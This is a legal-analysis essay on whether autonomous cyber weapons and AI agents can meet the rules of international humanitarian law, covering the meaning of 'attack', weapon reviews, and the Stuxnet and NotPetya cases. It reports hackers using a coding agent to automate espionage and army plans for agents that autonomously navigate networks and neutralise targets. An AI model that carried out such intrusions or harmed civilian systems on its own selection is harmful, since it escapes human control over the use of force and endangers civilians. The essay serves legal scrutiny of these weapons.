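# Can autonomous cyber weapons comply with international humanitarian law?

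## What an autonomous cyber weapon is and which rules of war it must meet

Several armed forces are developing software that could move through an enemy's computer networks and disable targets without a person steering it. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, and it determines whether they may use such software in war. IHL does not prohibit autonomy as such, but the people who release the software must be able to follow the ordinary rules on attacks. Whether they can depends on the weapon, the target and the network around the target.

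Whether a cyber weapon can be used lawfully depends partly on the network it is released into. Suppose a program switches off one model of radar. On a closed military network that holds only the enemy's radars, it raises few legal problems. On the open internet, it may also reach a civilian airport that bought the same model. A military lawyer could therefore approve the first use and refuse the second, even though the code is identical.

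### Autonomy, spreading and learning

A weapon is usually considered autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) describes this as the "standard view", common to the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and many scholars and campaigners. The definition does not require intelligence, so both a missile-defence system and a landmine can meet it. Under the US wording, a weapon is still autonomous if an operator can watch and override it, as long as it needs no further input to engage. Applied to code, the standard view gives a workable definition of an autonomous cyber weapon as software that is meant to cause harm amounting to an attack and that acts without real-time human control once released.

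Some definitions are stricter. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, which allowed it to say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think such definitions are harmful. They also object to making learning part of the definition, because a weapon that alters its own program in the field could hardly pass the tests that any lawful weapon must pass, so autonomous weapons would be unlawful almost by definition.

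In 2026, government experts meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which covers systems that can engage a target in a way that kills people. Most cyber weapons would target machines, so it is unclear how many the definition would cover. Lundgren and Wood object that it is too broad, because weapons built to destroy equipment can also kill people. On that reading, code that shuts down a power station might qualify.

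Acting without real-time control is distinct from two properties people often confuse with it, self-propagation and adaptation. Software is self-propagating if it can copy itself from one computer to another without a person directing each step. It is adaptive if it adjusts its behaviour to what it meets, beyond the responses a programmer wrote for it. Software can have any one of these three properties without the other two. A program that an agent plants by hand on one server, set to wipe the disk on a given date, acts alone but neither spreads nor adapts. A traditional worm spreads, but every copy follows the same fixed rules. DeepLocker, a demonstration by IBM Research, used machine learning to recognise its victim by face, voice or location, but it finished learning before release. The legal worry with a worm is where its effects will end up, while with adaptive software it is whether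 tests before release can predict what the weapon will do.

The older kind of autonomous software follows instructions of the form "if this happens, do that; otherwise do something else". Stuxnet, the worm that interfered with Iranian uranium centrifuges, checked each machine for one Siemens control program and did not deploy its payload if the program was missing. A lawyer with technical help can read such conditions before the software is released and know what it will do on a machine that meets them.

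An AI agent has no such list. Its user gives a language model a goal and a set of tools. The model produces a command, receives the network's response and uses it to produce the next command, repeating this until the agent reaches the goal or hits a limit. Nobody writes the sequence of commands in advance, and a second run from the same instructions may produce a different one. A lawyer can read the instructions and study how the agent behaved in tests, but this is weaker evidence than a list would be. Fixed code can also be unpredictable, because an author may know exactly how a worm behaves on each machine without knowing which machines it will reach.

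Much military software is not a weapon, however autonomous it is. A tool that only copies files, logs keystrokes or maps a network is a spying tool. Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations* describes a 2025 campaign in which hackers used Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, against roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state and classed the campaign as espionage. On those facts, the agent was not a weapon, even though it was highly autonomous.

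Software that patches flaws on its owner's network is not a weapon, though software that strikes back and wrecks an intruder's computer may be. The boundary can shift during an operation, because a spy with access to a network can later use it to deliver a destructive program. Lawyers also disagree about when code counts as a weapon. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, call Stuxnet "arguably" the first highly autonomous weapon, since the label depends on the definition.

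### The rules on attacks

IHL applies only in armed conflict, meaning fighting between states or sustained fighting that involves organised armed groups. Other law governs hacking in peacetime. Within a conflict, a weapon is not exempt because it is new. The ICRC holds in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that IHL covers all means and methods of warfare, including AI, and that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

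The duties under international humanitarian law (IHL) fall on states, other parties to a conflict and individual people. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States is not a party to it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Article 57 places its duties of verification on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which does not include a program. Asking whether a cyber weapon complies with IHL therefore means asking whether its users can comply while using it. The software does not need to understand the law, as long as someone applies the law to what it will do.

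Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 states the basic rule. Article 51 protects civilians and bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Article 52 protects civilian objects. It treats an object as a military objective only if the object contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A cyber attack that disables an air-defence server complies with the rule, but one that wipes every computer with the same operating system, whoever owns it, violates it.

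The second test in Article 52 matters for software that waits before it attacks. A server that handled military traffic when the planners chose it may host a school's records by the time the code runs. Some servers and cables serve military and civilian users at once. Lawyers call these dual-use objects. They can be lawful targets, but an attacker must consider the harm to civilians who depend on them.

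The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), bans an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An operation that cuts power to a command post breaks this rule if the planners can foresee that a hospital on the same line will also lose power, and that the harm to patients will be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The treaty gives no formula for "excessive". The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so bad results alone do not prove a violation, and a reckless release can still break the rule if it happens to cause little harm.

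Article 57 sets out the precautions. It opens with a duty of constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. For attacks it goes further:

- Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- They must choose means and methods that avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm, which is the civilian death, injury or damage that results from an attack on a lawful target.
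- They must not launch an attack that they expect to cause excessive harm.
- They must call off or pause an attack, even one already under way, once it is clear that the target is not a lawful one or that civilians would suffer excessive harm.
- They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

A cyber unit might meet the first and fourth of these duties by checking a server's function shortly before releasing the code, and by keeping a way to halt the code if the server turns out to run a clinic. All of these duties except constant care apply only to operations that count as attacks, and states disagree about which operations do.

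### The Tallinn Manual

No IHL treaty deals specifically with cyber operations, so advisers turn to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding 2017 study by nineteen international lawyers. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Estonia, led the drafting. The first edition, from 2013, covered the gravest cyber operations, including those in war, and the second added the law of peacetime. The CCDCOE states on its *Tallinn Manual* page that the book represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state, though people often call it NATO's manual.

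The Tallinn Manual consists of numbered rules, each followed by a commentary. The experts who wrote it adopted a rule only by consensus, so the rules show what all of them would accept as existing law. The commentary gives their reasons and records their disagreements, often as a majority and a minority view. A legal adviser therefore needs to know whether a reference to the manual rests on the agreement of every expert or the opinion of a few. The experts disagreed, for example, about the threshold at which a cyber operation counts as an attack. The Lieber Institute's September 2026 conference report, *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*, lists that question as still unresolved.

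The experts wrote very little about autonomy. Liivoja and Väljataga point out that their definitions of "software agents" and "worms" acknowledged that software can operate autonomously, but that they did not work out the legal consequences. The Geneva experts on autonomous weapons, at least up to 2021, also avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon, and the Pentagon left cyber out of its directive on autonomous weapons because time was short and the subject was already complicated. These omissions are odd because cyber tools tend towards autonomy by nature, since, as Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland argue in the same volume, programmers write them in advance to perform a task. The general rules still apply to autonomous code, but advisers largely have to work out for themselves how to apply them.

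A third edition of the *Tallinn Manual* may help. The CCDCOE launched the *Tallinn Manual 3.0* project in 2021, planned it to last five years, and invited experts to suggest how the rules and commentary should change to reflect what states now do. The project was still ongoing in August 2026, according to the author page of Marko Milanovic, one of its general editors, on the legal website Just Security. The new edition had not appeared by early December. The Lieber Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point, is drafting a separate book, the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. The US Naval War College organised an expert workshop in Copenhagen in the spring of 2026 that contributed to this book.

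### Use in war and state plans

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a state using an AI agent as a cyber weapon in an armed conflict. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 during the country's conflict with Russia, wiped computers without anyone directing it. It fits the broader definition of an autonomous cyber weapon if destroying data in that way amounts to an attack. Stuxnet fits more easily because it caused physical damage, but its makers used it outside any armed conflict.

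States do acknowledge cyber operations in war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in March 2026 that US Cyber Command had been among the "first movers" against Iran, as Nextgov reported in *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026). He credited space and cyber operations with disrupting communications and sensor networks. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, from RUSI, a British defence institute, notes that US forces also reportedly used cyber operations to disrupt Iranian air defences in 2025. These accounts describe only effects, which human operators, a fixed program or an agent could each have produced. Because governments keep operations secret, the absence of public reports of agents being used is weak evidence that none were.

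In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), the White House promised to adopt agentic AI rapidly, in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". The strategy does not mention the law of armed conflict. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that US Cyber Command's request for one AI programme rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027. France, Germany and the United Kingdom have also expressed interest in autonomous cyber capabilities.

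It is less clear how much autonomy American forces intend to allow. In an interview for Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, ruled out releasing a tool with no human in the loop and said existing military rules already cover the risk to hospitals and schools. Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of the cyber force, runs AI agents on the Army's own network under human oversight. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, spoke in October of reducing the guardrails step by step, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

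The same command has an early-stage offensive project called ECHOTRIBBLE. Documents that Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* describe a plan for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise the targets they identify. An agent that navigates autonomously might still need a person's approval to strike. A second-hand summary, Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), reports that the Army told contractors "neutralizing" could include disabling a threat permanently, disabling it temporarily, or deleting it from the target. Lawyers might well class permanent disabling as an attack and disagree about the other two.

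## Deciding whether an operation counts as an attack

Nearly all the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply only to attacks, which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A legal adviser therefore has to decide whether an operation, such as using an agent to delete a program from an enemy server, is an attack before assessing the weapon or the target.

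Whether a cyber operation counts as an attack depends on the effects its planners can reasonably expect. The everyday phrase "cyber attack" is broader and also covers theft and spying. Expected effects are harder to establish for an AI agent than for fixed code. An agent told to disable a server might stop one service, wipe the disk or corrupt the firmware, the low-level software built into a component. Lawyers disagree about which of these acts are attacks, so an adviser who cannot tell which one the agent will choose should not classify the operation by assuming the mildest.

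### Five readings of "attack"

In the Lieber Institute's September 2026 conference report, Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, orders the possible answers from narrowest to broadest.

An act can be violent because of its consequences. Releasing poison gas involves no blow or explosion, but everyone accepts that it is an attack. The narrowest interpretation of "attack", under which no cyber operation ever qualifies because sending code involves no violence, is therefore weak. Nobody defends it publicly, though Liivoja suspects that some of the states that refuse to discuss the subject may hold it privately.

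The next reading requires physical harm. Rule 92 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The manual's experts agreed that physical harm is enough but disagreed about whether it is necessary. Israel takes the strict view that it is. Roy Schöndorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general, argued in a 2020 speech that merely impairing how infrastructure works is insufficient, and pointed out that states have never regarded some kinds of electronic warfare as attacks. Jamming, for example, can completely block a radio link without damaging the equipment.

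Most of the Tallinn experts went further and counted a loss of function as damage if repairing it requires replacing physical components. The argument is that a machine that needs a new part is broken in the ordinary sense, whether a hammer or code broke it. Ukraine has recently endorsed this reading together with the physical-harm test. According to Liivoja, Ukraine's Green Paper appears to present the combination as a middle position between the Tallinn majority and a broader reading. That description is slightly odd, since most of the Tallinn experts had already accepted both parts.

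A minority of the experts thought that disabling a system is enough, even if nobody has to replace a part. France adopted a version of this view in 2019. It counts an operation as an attack if the target permanently stops providing its service, or if it stops temporarily and the victim has to do something to restore it, such as reinstalling a network. In *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2019), the ICRC likewise argued that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack, whatever the means.

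Supporters of the loss-of-function reading rely partly on the word "neutralisation", which appears beside destruction and capture in Article 52's test for a military objective. They argue that the word would have little purpose there if neutralising an object were never an attack. Opponents can answer that Article 52 describes the advantage an attacker seeks without specifying what kind of act must produce it. For example, an army can neutralise a bridge by shelling the road that leads to it.

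The better argument for this reading is based on the purpose of the rules. Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, wrote in 2026 that overly restrictive interpretations are hard to reconcile with the aim of protecting civilians. If a town's water pumps stop for a week, residents suffer whether or not the pumps are damaged. But it is hard to set a limit, because a website that is down for ten minutes has also lost its function. The French test deals with some of these cases according to whether the victim must act to restore the system.

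The United States does not fit neatly into any of these groups. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, as updated in 2023, treats reversible or temporary effects as signs that an operation is not an attack. Defacing a government web page or briefly interrupting communications, for example, would generally not count as an attack. Under the manual, a cyber attack that would destroy enemy computer systems must comply with distinction and proportionality. American advisers have factors to weigh but no firm rule for the many operations that fall between these examples, such as disabling a civilian network for a month without breaking it.

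The broadest reading of "attack" can include destroying or corrupting data, even if every machine keeps running. Whether this reading is correct depends largely on a separate dispute about the meaning of "object".

### Whether data is an object

Under the rules on attacks, only harm to people and damage to objects count. If data is an object, deleting a land registry destroys something the law protects. Otherwise, the deletion counts only if it also stops a machine from working or endangers someone.

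Most of the Tallinn experts concluded that data is not an object under existing law. They relied on the word's ordinary meaning and on the ICRC's 1987 commentary to the Protocol, which describes an object as something visible and tangible. The minority replied that this reading would leave pension records and bank accounts open to deletion while protecting the cheap computers that store them. Denmark and Israel have taken a position similar to the majority's, while Norway and Romania are among the states that apply the targeting rules to data itself. Liivoja notes that academics had argued for the latter view for years before states began to adopt it.

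The commentary is less decisive than it looks, because it dates from a time when registries were kept on paper and its main purpose was to distinguish things from abstractions such as the aim of an operation. Liivoja attributes the uncertainty to technology, which made data far more valuable than the Protocol's drafters could have predicted. But under the broad reading, which treats all data as an object, altering a single file on a civilian's laptop might be an attack, and a large amount of minor wartime hacking would need a full targeting assessment. A state could avoid this by protecting only data whose loss has serious effects, but it would then have to define how serious those effects must be.

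There is more agreement on data that belongs to specially protected services. Zhou reports that discussions so far have recognised that existing rules protecting certain objects and activities extend to the data they rely on. A hospital's patient records therefore have stronger legal protection than a tax office's files, whichever side is right about data in general.

A new treaty is unlikely to resolve either dispute soon. Liivoja considers broad treaty reform unrealistic for now and expects the law to develop through states' published positions, national legislation and operational guidance. Those positions help to interpret the existing treaty and count as evidence of customary law.

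### An example with a thousand computers

Suppose a state releases a program against a military supply database and expects it to reach 1,000 civilian computers as well. On 50 of them, it corrupts the firmware so badly that a technician must replace a part, although nothing is visibly broken. Another 600 stop working until their owners reinstall the software. The remaining 350 keep running but lose files. Depending on how the law is interpreted, anywhere from none to all of this expected damage counts legally.

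| Reading | Civilian computers that count as damaged | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| No cyber operation is an attack | 0 | No state publicly |
| Physical harm is necessary | 0 | Israel |
| Needing a new part is enough | 50 | Most Tallinn experts; Ukraine |
| Loss of function is enough | 650 | A minority of Tallinn experts; France; the ICRC |
| Loss of data is enough | 1,000 | States that treat data as an object, such as Norway and Romania |

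If the military database suffers nothing worse than the civilian machines do, the choice of reading can decide whether the operation is an attack. If it is an attack, the choice also affects how much civilian damage the planners must weigh against the military advantage. That weighing depends on what the computers do as well as how many are damaged, because losing a hospital's booking system matters more than losing a games console. If the planners had aimed the program at the civilian computers themselves, the principle of distinction would forbid the operation on any reading that made it an attack, whatever the military advantage.

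Foreseeable deaths and injuries count on every reading that accepts that a cyber operation can be an attack, including the strict physical-harm reading. If one of the 600 disabled computers dispatches ambulances, and the planners can foresee that patients will die while it is down, those deaths count. An adviser who follows the strict reading therefore still has to ask what each civilian computer is for, which may be impossible to find out when the software spreads by itself.

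### Evidence of harm without physical damage

How much the dispute matters in practice depends on how often cyber operations hurt civilians without breaking anything. In November 2018, the ICRC brought specialists to Geneva for three days to discuss what cyber operations could realistically do to people. They included staff from technology and security companies, defenders of hospitals and electricity grids, and people with experience of military cyber operations. The ICRC published the results in May 2019 as *The Potential Human Cost of Cyber Operations*.

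According to the 2019 report, the human cost of cyber operations observed up to then was limited, especially compared with the ordinary destruction of war. The experts worried most about health care, which they thought was particularly vulnerable, and about the industrial control systems that run power and water plants. They also warned that others could copy and reuse malicious tools. Their evidence came mostly from peacetime incidents, and the most capable armed forces keep their tools secret, so the experts could say little about the effects of cyber operations in a large war.

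By July 2026, wartime operations against energy infrastructure had cut power to hundreds of thousands of people, according to the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026). (ICT stands for information and communication technologies.) Other operations had disrupted transport, banking and water supplies, or kept people from receiving life-saving information. The ICRC now ranks disabling services and deleting data, even without physical damage, among the most important digital threats to civilians in war.

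The working paper's account of essential services names no particular conflict or operation, which makes the individual cases hard to check, and the ICRC has long favoured a broad definition of attack. But the readings diverge most on the cases the paper describes. Cutting power by disabling software that someone can reinstall is an attack on the French view, but on the Israeli view it is one only if the planners could expect it to cause injury, death or physical damage. The ICRC asks states to discuss further what limits IHL places on operations whose effects are not physical, rather than to adopt its own threshold.

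States have been doing some of this in the Global IHL Initiative, a diplomatic process that began in September 2024. According to Zhou, Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a first draft of the initiative's document on digital operations on 1 April 2026 and aimed to finish the text by the end of the year. In July the ICRC still called it forthcoming. The initiative published its guidance on war at sea, *Naval warfare* (2026), in September, and on 3 November the ICRC announced in *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) that guidance from the process had been published. It is unclear whether that guidance includes the final text on digital operations. The text would probably not settle the threshold anyway, since Zhou presents operations that disable systems without damaging them as an open question in the consultations.

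### When two states classify the same operation differently

Allies using the same weapon can be subject to different rules. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers describe a hypothetical case in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025). States A and B use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds, adapts to and exploits several targets without human intervention. Several enemy military systems stop working, and the effects spread to civilian systems, with severe consequences for the population.

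State A regards the operation as an attack, so it must apply Articles 51, 52 and 57(2), while State B regards it as an ordinary military operation and does not consider itself bound by them. Pouw and Pijpers fear that this encourages states to design operations that stay just below the threshold, where they can do a lot of harm under few rules.

If the "severe consequences" include deaths or injuries that State B's planners could have expected, the operation is an attack even on the physical-harm reading. State B can avoid the rules on attacks only if it has good grounds to expect nothing worse than disruption, and that forecast is hard to support when the malware picks its own targets and adapts its methods. To justify treating the operation as not an attack, State B would have to do much of the investigation that those rules require.

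### Duties that apply below the threshold

State B also keeps some duties whatever it calls the operation. One is constant care, which Pouw and Pijpers treat as binding on both states. The Protocol does not list the steps this duty requires, but a commander probably could not satisfy it without at least considering where self-propagating software might go. The American manual also prohibits operations that are not attacks from targeting civilians or their property unless this is militarily necessary. Beyond this the law is unsettled, and Pouw and Pijpers note that some lawyers doubt whether IHL governs such operations at all.

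The special protections are firmer. Parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical services at all times, which rules out disabling a military hospital's network even if the code damages nothing. In October 2024 states and the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement adopted what Gisel and Rodenhäuser, two ICRC lawyers, call "the first humanitarian ICT resolution". It calls on warring parties to respect and protect medical personnel, units and transports in their digital operations. Humanitarian relief has similar protection. Article 54 of the Protocol also forbids making objects that civilians need to survive, such as drinking-water installations, "useless" in order to deny them to civilians, and software can do that without causing physical damage.

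Software acting alone can respect these protections only if it can recognise a protected system or if its users keep it away from one. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem" that would mark the computers of medical units, as a red cross painted on the roof marks a hospital. The CCDCOE tested one design in a 2025 exercise, and the project moved towards real-world trials in July 2026. A program should be able to check for the emblem without revealing itself, so programmers could require that check before any harmful step. But a missing emblem would be weak evidence that a system is not medical. Liivoja explains that medical units must be able to switch the emblem off when it puts them at risk, and that only units that IHL recognises as medical may display it, so many clinics and health databases would carry no mark.

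## Reviewing the weapon before it is used

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This legal review examines the weapon in its normal or expected use, usually before there is a specific target, so a program can pass the review and still be unlawful to release against a particular network.

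### Who must carry out a review

Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol. It covers acquisition as well as development, so a party that buys malware from a contractor must review it just as it would malware it wrote itself. The United States, Israel, Iran and India are not parties, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires them to review new weapons.

Under Rule 110 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, all states must ensure that the cyber means of warfare they acquire or use comply with the law that binds them, but only parties to Additional Protocol I must follow the Article 36 review procedure. According to the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, the duty to review arguably applies to every state, since a state can hardly avoid using unlawful weapons without checking which ones are unlawful. Natalia Jevglevskaja examined state practice in *Weapons Review Obligation under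 Customary International Law* (2018) and concluded that no such customary duty had formed. Whether or not a non-party must conduct a review, it violates IHL if it uses an indiscriminate weapon.

### American review and testing rules

The United States reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Section 16.6 of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* extends this policy to weapons that use cyber capabilities. It adds that not every cyber capability is a weapon, and leaves the military departments to decide which ones need a review. A 2011 Air Force instruction, for example, covered software meant to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's systems or data, but not software meant solely to gain access for spying.

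The distinction between spying tools and weapons is hard to apply to an AI agent, because the same agent can copy files or wipe a disk depending on its instructions. A lawyer who cleared it as a spying tool has not examined what it would do if told to destroy something. It is safer to treat a change of purpose from spying to destruction as the adoption of a new weapon.

The best-known American rule on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Its list of exclusions begins with "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Congressional Research Service (2026) described the exclusion as still in place in March.

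The directive may have changed since then. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should change. The deadline fell on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, or whether that version would cover cyber weapons. Even if the exclusion remains, it removes only the extra senior approval. The legal review policy and IHL still apply.

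The United States also has testing rules specific to cyber weapons. *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), took effect on 15 July and covers any code, including AI, that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect. Before they finalise a test plan, testers must look for possible interactions with critical infrastructure. The tests cover more than twenty considerations, including reliability, misuse, how easily an outsider could take over the tool, and collateral damage. The instruction defines collateral damage broadly enough to include disruption of systems outside the target, so lawyers should get useful evidence whichever reading of "damage" their state adopts.

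These tests inform a legal review but do not replace it, and they may miss some of what an agent can do. The instruction excludes unmodified, publicly available software, so a unit might argue that an off-the-shelf language model needs no testing, even if the program the unit built around it does. Senior commanders can waive some of the tests in an emergency, but never all of them, and testers must complete the waived tests later. A waiver could leave a lawyer without the collateral damage results when they are most needed.

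### The order of a review

A reviewer first establishes what the program does to a machine, how it reaches other machines, and which networks the state expects to use it on. The reviewer then usually checks the weapon against narrow bans before general ones.

Treaties prohibit certain weapons, including chemical and biological weapons and lasers designed to blind. Software will rarely fall into these categories. The ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering is relevant if code can affect a person's body. The Tallinn experts gave the example of an enemy combatant with a pacemaker that an attacker can control remotely. If the combatant is a lawful target, the attacker may use the pacemaker to kill them, but may not repeatedly stop and restart their heart to cause pain.

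The reviewer also considers the rules on environmental damage and any other treaty rules that apply to the weapon's expected use. Article 56 of the Protocol, for instance, gives special protection to dams and nuclear power stations, because an attack could expose civilians to flooding or radiation. The reviewer would need to consider this article closely for a program written to control a dam's gates, but not for one written to disable a radar.

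For most cyber weapons, the outcome of the review depends mainly on whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. The reviewer can approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as use only on isolated military networks.

### The test for indiscriminate weapons

Rule 105 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies a test from Article 51 of the Protocol to cyber weapons. A weapon is unlawful if it cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or if its effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. A worm that damages computers at random fails the first requirement. A program that an operator plants on a military server may meet the first requirement but fail the second if it then damages every computer connected to the server. The American manual gives a similar example of a prohibited weapon, a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian internet systems.

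Under the test in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, users must be able to comply with IHL in all of the weapon's normal or expected circumstances of use. If one imaginable lawful use were enough, hardly any program would fail, because almost any malware is harmless to civilians on a sealed military network. A state that plans to release a worm on the open internet therefore cannot defend it by pointing out that it would be safe in a laboratory. But if the state approves the worm only for isolated networks and enforces that condition, those networks become the expected circumstances.

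#### Stuxnet

Stuxnet spread far beyond its target. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, reported about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. But Stuxnet interfered with machinery only if it found Siemens equipment and a particular arrangement of motor drives running at particular speeds, which fitted the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Its developers also limited how many computers it could infect from one USB drive and set it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

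Albright, Brannan and Walrond, in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), judged that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The known damage was therefore concentrated on the equipment its developers had chosen. Owners of other infected computers had to remove the code, but this was closer to inconvenience than damage. The Tallinn commentary supports this view, since it says that malware like Stuxnet satisfies the second requirement even if it spreads widely through civilian systems, as long as it damages only specific enemy equipment.

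Stuxnet would probably not have counted as an indiscriminate weapon. This conclusion is hypothetical because its makers used it outside any recognised armed conflict. It also does not settle whether the centrifuges would have been a military objective, which depends on the particular attack rather than the weapon.

#### NotPetya

The people who released NotPetya in June 2017 hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread by itself through company networks and made the computers it infected unusable, without checking what they were for. It mostly looked for machines on connected networks instead of searching the whole internet, which limited its spread somewhat. But it still reached other countries through the private networks of multinational companies.

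Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) reports a White House estimate that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. In Ukraine, the malware hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies, two airports and more than 22 banks. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Western governments blamed Russia's military for releasing NotPetya, but it also hit Russia's state oil company, Rosneft.

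The accounting program gave the attackers a way to reach businesses that paid tax in Ukraine. Those businesses make up most of the country's economy and are not a specific military objective. Some victims may have been lawful targets, but the code could not distinguish them from the rest, and nothing confined the damage to them. If disabling a computer counts as damage, NotPetya fails both requirements. The case against it is weaker if only physical harm counts, because most owners could restore their machines by reinstalling software. A reviewer who took that view would have to focus on foreseeable deaths and injuries, for example in the hospitals.

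The reviewer has to assess the harmful code together with its means of spreading. The code that NotPetya used to disable computers might have passed the review if it had been unable to spread and an operator had planted it by hand on one military server.

### Software that learns or adapts

A reviewer can read the conditions that decide when a program like Stuxnet acts. Such conditions are much harder to review in a weapon that uses machine learning, and the ICRC argues that machine learning can make a weapon unlawful in itself. In 2021 the ICRC called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, citing their indiscriminate effects, and it set out the legal argument in detail in a position paper in October 2025.

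The ICRC starts from the requirement that users be able to aim a weapon and limit its effects, for which they need to know what it will select and how reliably. If nobody can understand, predict or explain the system's output, using it is like "blind firing". The concern is greater if machine learning can change how the weapon works after an attack begins, because it may then apply force in ways its user did not foresee. The ICRC concludes that such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

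The paper defines autonomous weapons as ones that respond to sensors measuring properties such as heat, shape or movement, so it does not deal directly with software that attacks other software. Its argument extends easily to cyber weapons, though. A cyber weapon might select a machine by its operating system or network traffic, and its user would still need to know which machines fit that description.

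The argument applies less clearly to today's AI agents. Most use a model that does not learn during an operation, because its developers fix its parameters beforehand, but the agent still adapts its commands to each response from the network. A reviewer can test the same model that the unit will use, but cannot test every situation the agent will meet. The weapon's behavior is therefore hard to predict, even though the weapon does not, strictly speaking, change.

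The demand for an explanation also seems too strong. Article 51 requires that a weapon can be directed and its effects limited. A user might know from extensive testing that a program attacks only one type of radar controller without being able to explain how the program recognises it. Explanations are still useful because they can reveal that the program relies on something that happened to be true in the tests, such as a naming convention on the test network.

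Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on military ethics, rejects distinction as grounds for a general ban. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the principle regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves, since a bomb cannot tell soldiers from civilians either. The test is whether the user can predict a system's behaviour well enough for a particular mission, so a less predictable system will have fewer lawful uses.

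Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians also work. A precision bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers but would probably also shoot three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood assumes that the harm from the bomb would be proportionate and argues that the drone must then be lawful too. The attacker would even have to choose the drone, because it would kill fewer civilians. With either weapon, the attacker's target is the command centre, and the drone's mistakes are a predictable form of incidental harm.

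Wood acknowledges that this step is controversial. Many lawyers would see a difference between killing a civilian near the target and using a machine that will select civilians as targets. The example also depends on the building's walls, which confine the drone's errors and so let the attacker estimate how many civilians the drone will kill. An agent on a computer network may have no such boundary, and one mistaken identification could lead it to another organisation's systems.

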